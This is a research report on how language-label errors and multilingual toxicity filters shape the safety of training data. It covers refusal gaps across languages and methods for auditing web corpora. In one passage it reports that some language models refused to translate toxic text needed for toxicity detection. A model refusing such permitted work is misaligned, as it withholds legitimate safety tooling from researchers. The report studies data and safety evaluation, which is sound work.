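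Rathi and Radford provide some evidence about ordinary missed text. They gave larger models proportionally more training data, so if their classifier's error rate stayed the same, the largest model saw about thirty times as many missed medical tokens as the smallest. Yet filtering became more effective as models grew, with filtered models falling further behind unfiltered ones. A fixed number of missed tokens was therefore not enough to undo the filtering at these sizes. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which may learn a dangerous skill from a handful of examples. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, so they did not test whether this happens in the models that matter most.

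### What wrong language labels do to a model

None of these experiments varies the error rate of language labels and then measures a model's safety. The Spanish experiment comes closest to varying the error rate. *Deep Ignorance* measures dangerous knowledge but uses only English. The other experiments on language labels measure ordinary ability.

While building FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues compared two language identifiers, GlotLID and FT176 (the one used for FineWeb), by training models on the text each selected in nine languages with no confidence threshold. The models trained on GlotLID's selections did better in the languages with more data but slightly worse in those with less. The team chose GlotLID anyway because it covers many more languages.

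This comparison shows that the choice of language identifier can affect a model, but not how much a given error rate harms it, because the team didn't measure how many documents each identifier mislabelled. A model could also score higher because its identifier selected text that was more useful for the tests, even if more of that text was in the wrong language.

The team's threshold experiments show how noisy such comparisons can be. In Turkish, raising GlotLID's threshold from 0.704 to 0.724 removed only another 1.1% of documents, but the average test score dropped from 10.3% to 9.3%. At 0.75, the score was back to 10.2%. A one-point difference could therefore easily be due to chance. The gain of about two points from cleaning the Swahili data is more convincing.

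Mislabelled text can also teach a model a language its developers meant to leave out. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) ran a language identifier on every line of six corpora used to train "English" models, and estimated that the corpora contained between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens each. Non-English text made up only 0.78% of the training data for RoBERTa, an English model from 2019, and no single foreign language exceeded 0.15%.

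These are rough estimates, because the identifier made mistakes too. When Blevins and Zettlemoyer read 200 lines from a corpus of stories that it had labelled non-English, 55 were entirely in English, many of them snippets of dialogue, and 22 weren't language at all. The label was more often correct for lines from web corpora.

They then tested the models in about 50 languages on tasks such as telling nouns from verbs. RoBERTa generally did better in languages with more stray text in its training data, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7 depending on the task. After fine-tuning on the noun-and-verb task, it averaged only 2.65 points below XLM-R, a model deliberately trained on many languages. The correlation was much weaker for T5, another English model, partly because it can't process many characters outside the Latin alphabet.

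A correlation can't prove that the stray text caused these abilities. Languages with a lot of stray text also tend to be widely used, and some share vocabulary with English. But Blevins and Zettlemoyer found that grammatical similarity to English predicted RoBERTa's scores less well than the amount of text did. They suggested retraining the models on text known to be purely English, but did not do so. Shilov and colleagues ran a small version of that test. Their model was much worse at Spanish when they removed all the Spanish text than when they missed even a little, so stray text can teach a model some of a language.

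Rathi and Radford give an older example. The developers of GPT-2 trained it on English documents, some containing short French quotations, and could then get it to produce basic French.

Developers therefore can't assume that foreign text in an English corpus is harmless. A filter that uses an English word list may miss dangerous instructions in that text, and the model may have learned enough of the language to learn from them. But telling nouns from verbs is far easier than learning a laboratory method, and these studies didn't test whether a model can learn such a method from stray foreign text.

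There is also some evidence that cleaning a corpus improves a model less than one might expect. *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?* (2022) describes a Basque corpus collected from hand-picked websites. Human readers rated its quality above that of the similarly sized Basque parts of mC4 and CC-100, but models trained on it did no better on language-understanding tasks. The paper concludes that the amount of text and the range of subjects mattered more, and suggests that developers working on low-resource languages may gain more from larger and more varied corpora than from cleaning.

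That advice may not extend to safety, which the tests did not measure. They covered only Basque and did not ask the models to write anything, and the paper notes that quality could matter more for writing. The Basque corpora also differed in their sources and subjects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wrong labels. Basque would not show the worst of those effects either, because it has no close living relative that an identifier could confuse it with.

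## Safety coverage across languages in trained models and their data

Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders can't check which languages a harm filter covered or what it missed. Apertus, the Swiss project that retroactively removed opted-out websites from its training data, is an exception. Its developers released the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, the toxicity classifiers and the code for rebuilding the training data.

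### Nine toxicity classifiers for 1,811 languages

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues report in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (2025) that Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. The language count comes from FineWeb2's labels, so it includes languages such as Gilaki, even though most of the text labeled Gilaki in FineWeb2 was in other languages.

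The team built toxicity classifiers for nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. The multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa turns each document into an embedding, and a small neural network for the document's language turns the embedding into a toxicity score. The networks learned mainly from a public dataset of texts rated for violence and abuse and for bias about origin, gender, religion and ability. None of these categories covers dangerous technical knowledge. Toxic examples were scarce, so the team counted any text with a rating above zero as toxic.

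In each of the nine languages, the team removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores. They left text in low-resource languages as it was in FineWeb2, which filters for harm only by web address.

The team did not apply the nine-language filter to any of the English web text in the first stage of training. All of that text came from FineWeb-Edu, which the team exempted on the grounds that its educational classifier had already filtered it. The team used the larger version of FineWeb-Edu, which accepts pages with an educational score of 2 out of 5, and some harmful pages probably reach that score.

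Several large languages have no toxicity classifier either. FineWeb2 has 605 million documents in Russian and 428 million in German, according to *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study of toxicity classifiers led by researchers at Meta. The German documents went through a toxicity filter, but the Russian ones did not. Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that they applied no quality or toxicity filtering beyond the 20 languages with the most data, and they describe toxicity classifiers for only nine. The others among the 20 apparently had only a quality filter.

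This gap has since widened. The Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS (2026) announced the release of Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. *Apertus 1.5* reports that the new version extends quality filtering from 20 languages to 100 but keeps the same toxicity filters. The new quality classifier learns to reject fluent text of little use rather than obvious junk. Like earlier quality classifiers, it may accept well-written abuse.

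### What a fixed 5% cut removes

Removing the same share of text from every filtered language avoids the uneven losses of a single score threshold, which could remove 1% of one language and 20% of another. The team trained each classifier on equal numbers of toxic and harmless examples, so its scores aren't realistic probabilities for web text, and a score of 0.8 may mean different things in Polish and Chinese.

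The amount of toxic text that remains can still differ greatly. The table shows the best possible result of a 5% cut, which is what happens if the classifier ranks every toxic document above every harmless one.

| Toxic share before the cut | Toxic documents removed | Removed documents that are toxic | Toxic share after the cut |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
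| 10% | 50% | 100% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 25% | 100% | 15.8% |

Deleting 5% of documents in every language removes mostly harmless documents where toxic text is rare and leaves toxic ones behind where it is common, however good the classifier is. Mendu and colleagues estimated that 3.9% of FineWeb pages were toxic, which suggests that 5% is reasonable for English, although they defined toxicity differently. In describing the filter, Hernández-Cano and colleagues give no toxic share for any of the nine languages, and no precision or recall.

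A wrong language label can change whether a document goes through a toxicity classifier. A German page labelled as Alemannic would skip the classifier because Alemannic doesn't have one. A Galician page labelled as Portuguese would go through the Portuguese classifier, which might work fairly well on it because the languages are so similar. Mislabelling text in a small language as a larger relative can therefore give it some harm filtering it would otherwise lack, but it also removes that text from the small language's corpus.

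Misfiled documents can also weaken the filter for the language they are filed under. If 2% of the documents labelled Dutch were garbled or foreign pages, and the Dutch classifier gave them all very high scores, they would make up two-fifths of the 5% that the filter removes. An equal number of toxic Dutch documents could then stay in the corpus. With a fixed score threshold, the filter would still delete the misfiled pages, but no toxic documents would stay in their place.

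For a large language, wrong labels probably let through far fewer toxic documents than the classifier's own misses do. Suppose that 0.1% of FineWeb2's German documents were labeled as a language with no toxicity classifier, and that 4% of German documents were toxic. About 17,000 toxic documents would skip the filter, while a classifier that missed a fifth of the toxic documents it checked would let through about 3.4 million. But the 428,000 mislabeled documents would outnumber all of FineWeb2's Amharic documents, so they could easily outnumber the genuine documents in a small language's corpus.

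### Searching the data for dangerous words

Full-text search can show what the filters left in the training data. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) built a full-text index of 8.6 trillion tokens of Apertus's data. About 4.8 trillion of these come from FineWeb-Edu and 3.6 trillion from FineWeb2 and its quality-filtered version, and most of the rest is computer code. Building and searching the index took less than 0.1% of the computing power used to train the models.

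The index uses Elasticsearch, a common search program that records which documents contain each word, so it can look up a word or phrase without reading the whole corpus. Before indexing, it removes HTML, splits the text into words, changes capitals to lower case and replaces accented letters with plain ones. Unlike OLMoTrace, which finds exact runs of text, it also allows approximate matches and combinations of terms.

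The team searched for terms from two lists of offensive words and a list of 17 chemical names. One of the offensive-word lists is the multilingual version of the list used to filter C4. The table gives the number of documents, in millions, that contain at least one listed term.

| Language of the list | Terms on the C4 list | Documents, C4 list | Documents, chemical names |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 403 | 661.6 | 2.96 |
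| French | 91 | 202.5 | 0.12 |
| Italian | 168 | 18.5 | 0.23 |
| German | 66 | 14.9 | 0.58 |
| Esperanto | 37 | 3.1 | – |
| Arabic | 38 | 1.7 | – |
| Filipino | 14 | 0.6 | – |
| Thai | 31 | 0.3 | – |
| Kabyle | 22 | 0.0001 | – |
| Spanish | – | – | 0.22 |
| Portuguese | – | – | 0.22 |
| Dutch | – | – | 0.12 |
| Serbo-Croatian | – | – | 0.04 |

The second offensive list, Weaponized Words, matched 1,246 million English documents, 16.8 million French, 9.9 million German and 1.6 million Italian. It has 592 terms in English but only 21 to 44 in each of the other three languages.

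Altemir Mariñas and colleagues conclude that low-resource languages contain less harmful content. Their counts of word-list matches can't support this, because they aren't adjusted for the length of each list or the amount of text in each language. A list of 14 Filipino words will miss far more abuse than a list of 403 English ones. Most matches are also poor evidence of harm. The most frequent English terms on the C4 list were "sex", "sexual" and "sexually", which often appear in medical and legal writing.

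Some of the counts by language are probably also wrong. The words *con*, *péter* and *bitte* account for almost all of the French matches. *Con* is also Spanish and Italian for "with", *bitte* is German for "please", and *péter* without its accent matches the name Peter. The searches therefore seem to have included documents in other languages. This would also explain why Esperanto, which has few speakers, had ten times as many matches as Thai. Thai may also have lost some matches because it is written without spaces, which makes it harder to split into words.

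The chemical search has the same limitations. Most of its matches were for common substances that people usually mention for reasons unrelated to weapons. However, the team found that rare terms with a clear link to chemical weapons also occurred substantially outside English. Chemical names can be spelled alike in several languages, so the counts may not show which languages the documents are in, and a document that mentions such a term may be a history book or a treaty. Still, the result is a good reason not to limit a filter for dangerous knowledge to English. Apertus's toxicity classifiers would not replace such a filter, since they were trained to recognise abuse and bias.

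### How well toxicity classifiers work across languages

Developers without a toxicity classifier for a language can translate its text into English and use an English classifier. *Translate, then Detect* compares this approach with direct classification in 17 languages, using human-labelled test sets. It measures performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

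Translation did better in 13 of 16 languages when the available classifier had trained on a different kind of text from the test set, but in only three of seven when the classifier had trained on the same kind. These comparisons use the best combination of translator and classifier for each language, chosen after seeing the results, which favored translation because it had more combinations to choose from. With one fixed classifier, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

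Translation generally helped more in languages with more web text and better translation systems, so it helps least where classifiers are scarcest. Some language models also refused to translate toxic text. Training them specifically for translation reduced these refusals but sometimes made toxicity detection worse in low-resource languages. A pipeline that uses a translator also needs correct language labels, because systems such as Meta's NLLB require the source language as an input.

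Another approach is to use a single classifier for all languages. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), from a Meta team, presents OmniTOX, which covers more than 1,600 languages. An encoder gives sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings, whatever their language, and a small network scores each embedding. This removes the need to route documents to separate classifiers.

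OmniTOX had an average AUC of 0.86 over 30 languages, compared with 0.80 for its predecessor, MuTox. A version trained only on English and Spanish examples reached 0.82, which suggests much of what the network learns carries over to other languages. But scores for individual languages ranged from 0.664 to 0.972, and the team had no labelled text for testing the other 1,570 or more languages.

These scores are easier to interpret alongside Apertus's 5% cut. The table applies OmniTOX's AUCs to an invented corpus in which 4% of documents are toxic and the scores of toxic and harmless documents follow bell curves of equal width. It does not estimate how well Apertus's own classifiers work.

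| AUC | Toxic documents removed | Removed documents that are toxic |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.972 (best language) | 75% | 60% |
| 0.86 (average) | 39% | 31% |
| 0.664 (worst language) | 14% | 11% |

An average classifier would miss most of the toxic documents, even though the cut is large enough to remove them all. In the worst language, most of the deleted text would be harmless and most of the toxic text would remain. Extending a filter to 1,600 languages could therefore remove little of the toxic text in some of them while still deleting harmless text.

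### What other developers disclose

Much less is public about filtering in other models. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often reveal very little about their training data beyond the number of tokens. They name a few exceptions, including EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues say that widely used models typically come with only broad information about their sources. Neither group surveyed which languages each company's harm filter covers, so some companies may have published more than these remarks suggest.

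A developer can truthfully report "multilingual filtering" whether the filter covers nine languages or a hundred. To judge the claim, an outsider would need the list of languages, the share of text removed in each, and the classifier's error rates. Apertus provides the first two for its toxicity filter.

*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) points out that multilingual filtering depends heavily on how well detectors work outside the languages they were trained on. This filtering may remove ordinary dialect expressions or reclaimed slurs.

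### Why models refuse less often in low-resource languages

Safety differs between languages in trained models too. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so their refusals there still depended partly on whether a request was harmful.

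The gap varied by model. Gemma 2 refused 70.3% of harmful requests in low-resource languages, while Llama 3.1 refused 32.5% and Qwen2.5 refused 28.8%. All three date from 2024 and are much smaller than today's best models, so the gap may have changed.

Researchers have proposed several explanations, which lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What should be true | What should help |
|---|---|---|
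| Too little pretraining text | The model understands the language poorly and has trouble telling harmful requests from harmless ones | More and better text in the language |
| Too little safety training | The model understands the request but hasn't learned to refuse it in that language | Examples of refusals and helpful answers in the language |
| Failure to act on recognised harm | The model's internal activity distinguishes harmful requests, but this doesn't lead to a refusal | Adjusting how the model uses that information |

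The explanations overlap, since a lack of safety training could cause a failure to act, and poor pretraining could make safety training less effective. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies and listed uneven pretraining, a lack of preference data from native speakers, and poor transfer between languages as causes. Preference data consists of answers that people or models have compared, and developers use it to teach a model which answers are better. Dan and colleagues found that it is concentrated in a few high-resource languages. Apertus has a similar imbalance, with 1,811 languages in its pretraining data and 149 in its post-training data.

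### Evidence that models recognise the harm

To test the third explanation, Aziz and colleagues looked for a harm signal inside the models. A model represents each request as a long list of numbers, *h*, at each stage of processing. They averaged these lists over harmful requests and over harmless ones in ten high-resource languages. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, *v*, and a request's harmfulness score is its position along that direction:

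*v* = (*μ*<sub>harmful</sub> − *μ*<sub>harmless</sub>) / ‖*μ*<sub>harmful</sub> − *μ*<sub>harmless</sub>‖

score = *h* · *v*

The scores also separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource languages. Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, often even when the model refused fewer than half of the harmful requests. But harmful requests in low-resource languages tended to score lower, so fewer reached the level at which the models usually refused.

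The team then trained a classifier on the high-resource languages and recalibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. When the classifier labelled a request harmful, they strengthened the harm signal inside the model. The average gap between refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points. The model must already have had useful information about harm in these languages, because so few examples couldn't have produced this much improvement without it.

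The models still answered many harmful requests. The classifier had missed 94% of those that Gemma answered, but it had caught 68% of those that Qwen answered. Recognising harm and refusing therefore seem to be partly separate. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar result for another model in English and several Indian languages. That model's harm signals were closely aligned across languages, but the internal change that produced a refusal pointed in a direction almost unrelated to them. Strengthening the harm signal at one layer no longer made refusal more likely by the final layers.

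### Evidence that recognition itself is weaker

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that Aziz and colleagues' test was too easy because its harmless requests looked very different from the harmful ones. A score could separate the two by wording or subject without detecting harm. Balani and Panda trained a classifier on a model's internal activity in English and tested it in nine other languages, first with ordinary harmless requests and then with XSTest, a benchmark of safe and unsafe requests that resemble each other. The table gives some of the AUCs for the models Qwen2.5 and Aya Expanse.

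| Language | Qwen, easy test | Qwen, hard test | Aya, hard test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

The Amharic results on the hard test were close to chance. Poor pretraining would explain this better than a failure to act, because the models showed little sign of recognising the harm. In Telugu and Swahili, the signal was weaker than in English but still useful. Aziz and colleagues' recalibration could work with a signal like that, so their results don't conflict with these.

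Translation errors may have affected the hard test, because Balani and Panda translated its requests with a small translation model. Two requests in XSTest may differ in a single word, such as whether someone wants to kill a person or a computer process, and mistranslating that word could erase the difference. They checked translation quality by translating the requests back into English and measuring the overlap with the originals. Telugu and Vietnamese had similar overlap, but Telugu's AUC fell about ten times as much. Poor translation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but average overlap may not reveal errors in the words that matter most.

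The paper also describes its "harmful" requests as safe ones written to resemble unsafe ones, which would make the whole test set harmless. XSTest contains both safe requests and unsafe counterparts, so the description is probably wrong, but the code is worth checking.

How a model splits words may also matter. Qwen needed 8.19 tokens in Telugu for each English word, compared with 1.07 in Mandarin. Once Balani and Panda accounted for this and for translation quality, a language's resource level was no longer a statistically significant predictor. However, nine languages are too few to separate these causes, and Hindi had only a small drop even though it also needed many tokens.

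A model can look safer in a language because it understands that language poorly. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal of 99.2% of tasks in English, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. The average rate of harmful responses fell from 64.3% to 52.7%, while refusals stayed near 25% and the models more often failed to produce a usable answer. A benchmark that counts only harmful responses would record the drop as an improvement in safety.

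### How far wrong labels are to blame

None of these studies changed the language labels in a model's training data, so they can't show how much of the safety gap comes from wrong labels. The most plausible connection is through pretraining. If a language identifier misses Yoruba text or fills the Yoruba corpus with other languages, the model has less chance to learn Yoruba. Labels on web pages probably matter less for safety training, because developers usually write, collect or translate safety data separately.

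Unfiltered toxic text could also contribute, but there is little evidence that it does. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues note that Apertus does well on toxicity tests despite the many offensive words in its data. Comparing Apertus's safety in filtered and unfiltered languages wouldn't isolate the filter's effect, because the nine filtered languages also have far more text than most of the others.

Even grouping languages by resources depends on language labels. Developers rarely publish how much of each language they trained on, so Aziz and colleagues used each language's share of Common Crawl instead. Those shares come from a language identifier, so they are unreliable for rare languages.

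Their results allow a rough check on whether labels are the main cause. Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala have scripts that few other languages use, which should make them easier to label correctly. Swahili and Yoruba use Latin letters and are easier to confuse with other languages. If wrong labels caused most of the gap, the models should have refused harmful requests less often in Swahili and Yoruba than in the other four. The three models refused an average of 46% of harmful requests in Swahili and Yoruba and 43% in the other four. A comparison of six languages can't rule out a smaller effect, especially since nobody outside the companies knows how these models' training data was labelled.

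## Auditing practices, their yield and their cost

A developer who holds the training data can have people read the documents to find labelling errors, instead of guessing at them from a model's behaviour. People can read only a tiny share of a web corpus, so an audit's yield depends heavily on how they choose documents. An October 2026 audit of the Slovak part of FineWeb2 compared several ways of choosing them.

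### The Slovak audit

For *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan had an AI agent look for systematic defects in 26,470,482 documents from 351,844 sites. The agent could count and group documents without limit by metadata such as web address, crawl, language score and number of listed swear words, but it could read at most 300 documents per run. Its instructions named no kind of defect and did not mention Czech, Slovak's closest large relative.

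For each defect, the agent had to write a test, a database query that selects the affected documents. One test selects every page hosted under firebaseapp.com or web.app, two domains of a free Google hosting service. The tests use only metadata, so the team could count their matches exactly across the whole corpus.

Three runs with Claude Sonnet 5 cost between $2.21 and $2.84 each and produced seven different tests. A native speaker judged a random sample of each test's documents, mixed with 25 random documents from the corpus. The speaker saw neither the web addresses nor the reason for each document's selection. A document counted as defective if it was in Czech, in a fairly even mix of Slovak and Czech, in some other language, or unusable as text.

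| What the test selects | Documents | Share of corpus | Judged defective |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Content farm on free hosting | 1,408,437 | 5.32% | 14 of 19 |
| Adult spam, three or more listed words | 102,474 | 0.39% | 16 of 19 |
| Adult spam outside .sk and .cz sites | 94,946 | 0.36% | 10 of 12 |
| Machine-translated health articles | 73,835 | 0.28% | 1 of 14 |
| Adult spam, more than five listed words | 52,354 | 0.20% | 20 of 20 |
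| Czech according to three identifiers | 44,251 | 0.17% | 17 of 21 |
| The same, without the free hosting sites | 31,795 | 0.12% | 9 of 17 |

The team accepted a test if at least half of its judged documents were defective. Six of the seven tests passed, but several overlap, so together they cover only three kinds of defect.

The content farm is by far the largest. Its pages combine scraped fragments about money, jobs and other subjects, and they are long enough to supply 12.3% of the corpus's words. The farm hardly existed before 2022 but made up 38.7% of one crawl in early 2023. FineWeb2's filters were unlikely to catch it, because the farm's pages have an average language score of 0.98 and are almost never near-copies of each other.

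Stricter settings would have raised the farm's share of the corpus from 5.3% to about 8.6%. The team tried a minimum language score of 0.9, at most two near-copies, and agreement from three other identifiers. These settings kept 86.6% of the farm's pages but only 52.0% of all other documents.

The 1.4 million figure includes every page on those hosting addresses, and some of those pages are ordinary. If a rate of 14 of 19 is representative, about a million are defective, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 1.2 million.

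The rejected test selected health articles that appear to be machine-translated from Russian. Nearly all the articles the speaker read were in usable Slovak, and the guidelines allowed decent translations. Nobody checked whether the medical advice was right, so these pages could still matter for safety.

The last test in the table only just passed, and its true rate could be anywhere from 31% to 74%. Yet when the same three identifiers all labelled a sentence Czech on Tichý and Libovický's benchmark, they were right 256 times out of 257. That test set had 491 sentences that were only Czech and 36 that were only Slovak, whereas Slovak text vastly outnumbers Czech in the corpus, so precision is much lower there.

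### Cheaper samples and missing recall

Šuppa and colleagues also tried four simpler audits. In each, the same model, without tools, read the beginnings of 300 documents chosen by a fixed rule and proposed tests.

| Audit | Documents read | Model cost | Confirmed tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lowest language scores | 300 | $1.03 | 4 |
| Random documents | 300 | $1.22 | 2 |
| Conflicting language labels | 300 | $1.16 | 2 |
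| Largest groups of near-copies | 300 | $1.06 | 2 |
| Agent, first run | 197 | $2.21 | 2 |
| Agent, second run | 180 | $2.84 | 3 |
| Agent, third run | 173 | $2.45 | 3 |

The sample with the lowest language scores led to more confirmed tests than any agent run, at less than half the cost. The margin was one test, from a single run, and appeared only after the team recovered seven labels that a tabulation error had dropped. The comparison gives no reason to pay for an agent first, though it doesn't prove that static samples are better.

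Only the agent runs produced confirmed tests for the adult spam. All of that spam contains at least three listed swear words, so a developer who sorted documents by that count would have found it too. Only the cheap samples led to confirmed tests for a small farm of adult tag pages and an advertising widget that had spread across unrelated sites. The agent added an exact count for each defect and explained why the pipeline had missed it.

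None of these audits measured recall, so nobody knows how many defective documents the tests miss. Two of the 25 randomly chosen documents were defective, which is compatible with a true rate between 2% and 25%. At the upper end, the corpus would contain 6.6 million defective documents, four times as many as all seven tests combined select.

A fourth run, which used a stronger model and cost $8.17, found an error in the metadata itself. The language score is supposed to be a probability, but it is above 1.0 in 10,691,128 documents (40.4% of the corpus). fastText adds 0.00001 to each probability before taking its logarithm, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, and FineWeb2 stored the result unchanged. The excess is too small to affect which documents pass a threshold of 0.667, but a program that computes log(1 − score), for example, would fail on two-fifths of the corpus. The team found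 the same error in FineWeb2 samples in 11 of 12 languages.

### How many documents to read

If a share *p* of a corpus is defective, the chance that a random sample of *n* documents contains no defective ones is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible at 95% confidence. It is close to 3/*n*.

| Documents read without finding an error | Error rate still possible | Slovak documents affected |
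|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 14% | 3.7 million |
| 100 | 3% | 780,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 260,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 79,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2,600 |

By the same formula, an auditor must read about 30,000 documents to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a defect that affects 1 document in 10,000. Kreutzer and colleagues report that their volunteers took from under two minutes to two hours to audit 100 sentences. At those rates, 30,000 sentences would take between about 10 and 600 hours, and whole documents would take longer.

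A small sample with no apparent problems can make a corpus look cleaner than it is. For *SomaliWeb v1*, a native speaker read 20 documents and judged all of them suitable for training. An automatic scan of the corpus found that about 7.9% of documents contain something that looks like an email address. A random sample of 20 would include no such document about one time in five.

Small samples work well for detecting gross defects. Signoroni and Rychlý found 12 usable examples among 100 from HPLT 3.0's Lombard text, so the true share of usable examples was almost certainly between 7% and 20%. Reading another thousand examples would not have changed the conclusion that the corpus needs cleaning.

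Stratified sampling reduces the number of documents an auditor has to read to find rare defects. The auditor divides the corpus into groups and reads more from those where errors are likely. In the Slovak corpus, 0.49% of documents have a language score below 0.8. If a defect that affects 1 document in 10,000 occurs only in that group, it affects 1 in 49 documents there, and reading about 145 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing it. This would miss a defect that occurs only elsewhere, so the auditor also needs to sample the rest of the corpus.

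To estimate the overall error rate, the auditor must weight each group by its size:

overall error rate = Σ<sub>h</sub> *W<sub>h</sub>* × *p<sub>h</sub>*

Here *W<sub>h</sub>* is group *h*'s share of the corpus and *p<sub>h</sub>* is the error rate in its sample. Suppose low-scoring documents make up 0.49% of the corpus, and an audit finds 30 errors in a sample of 150 of them and 2 errors in a sample of 200 other documents. The overall error rate is 0.0049 × 20% + 0.9951 × 1%, or about 1.1%. Adding up the raw counts would give 32 of 350, or 9.1%.

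The same method helps with harmful text. Mendu and colleagues used a deliberately broad prompt to cut a million web pages to about 50,000 candidates, then drew pages from these for experts to label. The prompt had missed no harmful pages in a trial on about 200 pages. The method is weakest on the about 950,000 pages that the prompt excluded. If an auditor read 300 of them and found nothing harmful, as many as 9,500 could still be harmful.

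With a full-text index like the one Altemir Mariñas and colleagues built for Apertus, a developer can find every indexed document that contains a given chemical name, without sampling. The search misses documents that describe the substance only in other words.

### What each check catches

Comparing several language identifiers picks out documents that at least one of them has probably mislabelled. They disagreed on 3.12% of the Slovak corpus, including all the documents that the two Czech tests selected. The comparison misses errors that the identifiers share, and it was little use against the content farm, where all three extra identifiers agreed with the Slovak label on 87% of pages.

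When language classifiers disagree about a document, a developer can delete it or have someone read it. Fedorova and colleagues tested deletion on three languages of northern Italy. Keeping only text on which GlotLID and OpenLID-v3 agreed raised precision from about 97% to 98.5%, but removed 45% of the Venetian samples. For small languages, it is better to have someone read the disputed documents than to delete them.

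*MameLoshnLM* (2026) combines a second language identifier, run over all of mC4's Yiddish text, with a manual review of hundreds of websites. Only 42.2% of the documents were genuine, high-quality Yiddish from validated sources. Judging whole websites also lets a reviewer cover more text in the same time, as it did in the Uyghur audit.

Penedo and colleagues set a separate confidence threshold for each language. Such thresholds remove text that the language identifier labels with low confidence, but they can't catch fluent spam or text that is mislabeled with high confidence.

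Word lists can catch some of those confident mistakes, depending on how strictly they are applied. In *KréyoLID*, Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2025) tested a list for French Guianese Creole on 200 Wikipedia articles in that language and 9,800 in French, varying how many listed words an article had to contain.

| Listed words required | Creole articles found | French articles wrongly selected |
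|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 197 | 1,068 |
| 3 | 176 | 38 |
| 5 | 158 | 4 |
| 10 | 118 | 0 |

When the filter required five words from the list, 98% of the selected articles were in Creole. But if Creole made up 1 web page in 100,000, and other pages matched the list as often as these French articles did, only about 2% of the selected pages would be in Creole. Requiring ten words might not prevent this. It produced no errors in 9,800 articles, but the false positive rate could still be 0.03%, which is high enough to produce the same result.

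The list's main advantage is speed, as GlotLID took over 200 times as long on the same articles. So the team could search a crawl of 2.6 billion pages in a few hours and use the slower tools only on the small part that remained.

The same lists can recover text that a pipeline has removed. FineWeb2's builders published the documents their filters had removed, and Dent and colleagues searched those documents for text in several Creoles.

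| Language | Kept documents that match the list | Removed documents that match the list |
|---|---:|---:|
| Haitian Creole | 222,800 | 351,000 |
| Mauritian Creole | 7,800 | 6,900 |
| Réunion Creole | 7,400 | 3,500 |
| Lesser Antillean Creole | 900 | 7,400 |

Restoring the matches would make the Haitian corpus about 2.6 times as large and nearly double the Mauritian one. The team read some of the recovered text and found that most of it was in the right language or a close relative, but did not report a precision figure. The search also misses Creole pages that GlotLID labelled as French, because the removed files contain only documents it labelled as Creole. Any restored text should still go through the harm filter.

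Speakers of a language catch errors that automatic signals miss, such as fluent nonsense or text in a close dialect. But they can disagree, and one person's standard can shift. Halfway through the Slovak audit, the team clarified that a fluent page counts as junk if it exists only to place links or keywords. The speaker had already assigned 117 of the 255 labels and kept them without rechecking the documents. Reading a document also can't confirm its licence or date.

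### Estimating recall with known documents

Auditors can measure recall by planting documents with known correct labels, called seeds, and counting how many the pipeline handles correctly. Seeding seems untested on web corpora for language models, so what follows is a proposal.

The developer adds the seeds as raw web pages before text extraction and records what happens to each one at every step. Suppose the pipeline removes 270 of 300 harmful seeds. Estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% interval from 86% to 93%. If *r* is the recall and the filter removed *C* documents that really were harmful, the number it missed is about

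*C* × (1 − *r*) / *r*

With *C* = 9,000 and *r* = 0.9, about 1,000 harmful documents remain, or between 700 and 1,500 given the uncertainty in *r*.

The estimate will be too high if the seeds are clean articles like those that trained the filter. A useful set includes forum posts, misspelled and mixed-language text, badly extracted PDFs, and pages from sources the filter has never seen. The developer also has to keep deduplication from matching seeds to copies already in the crawl, and remove every seed before training. For dangerous subjects, seeds can cover related but harmless facts, much as *Deep Ignorance* tested its models on proxy knowledge.

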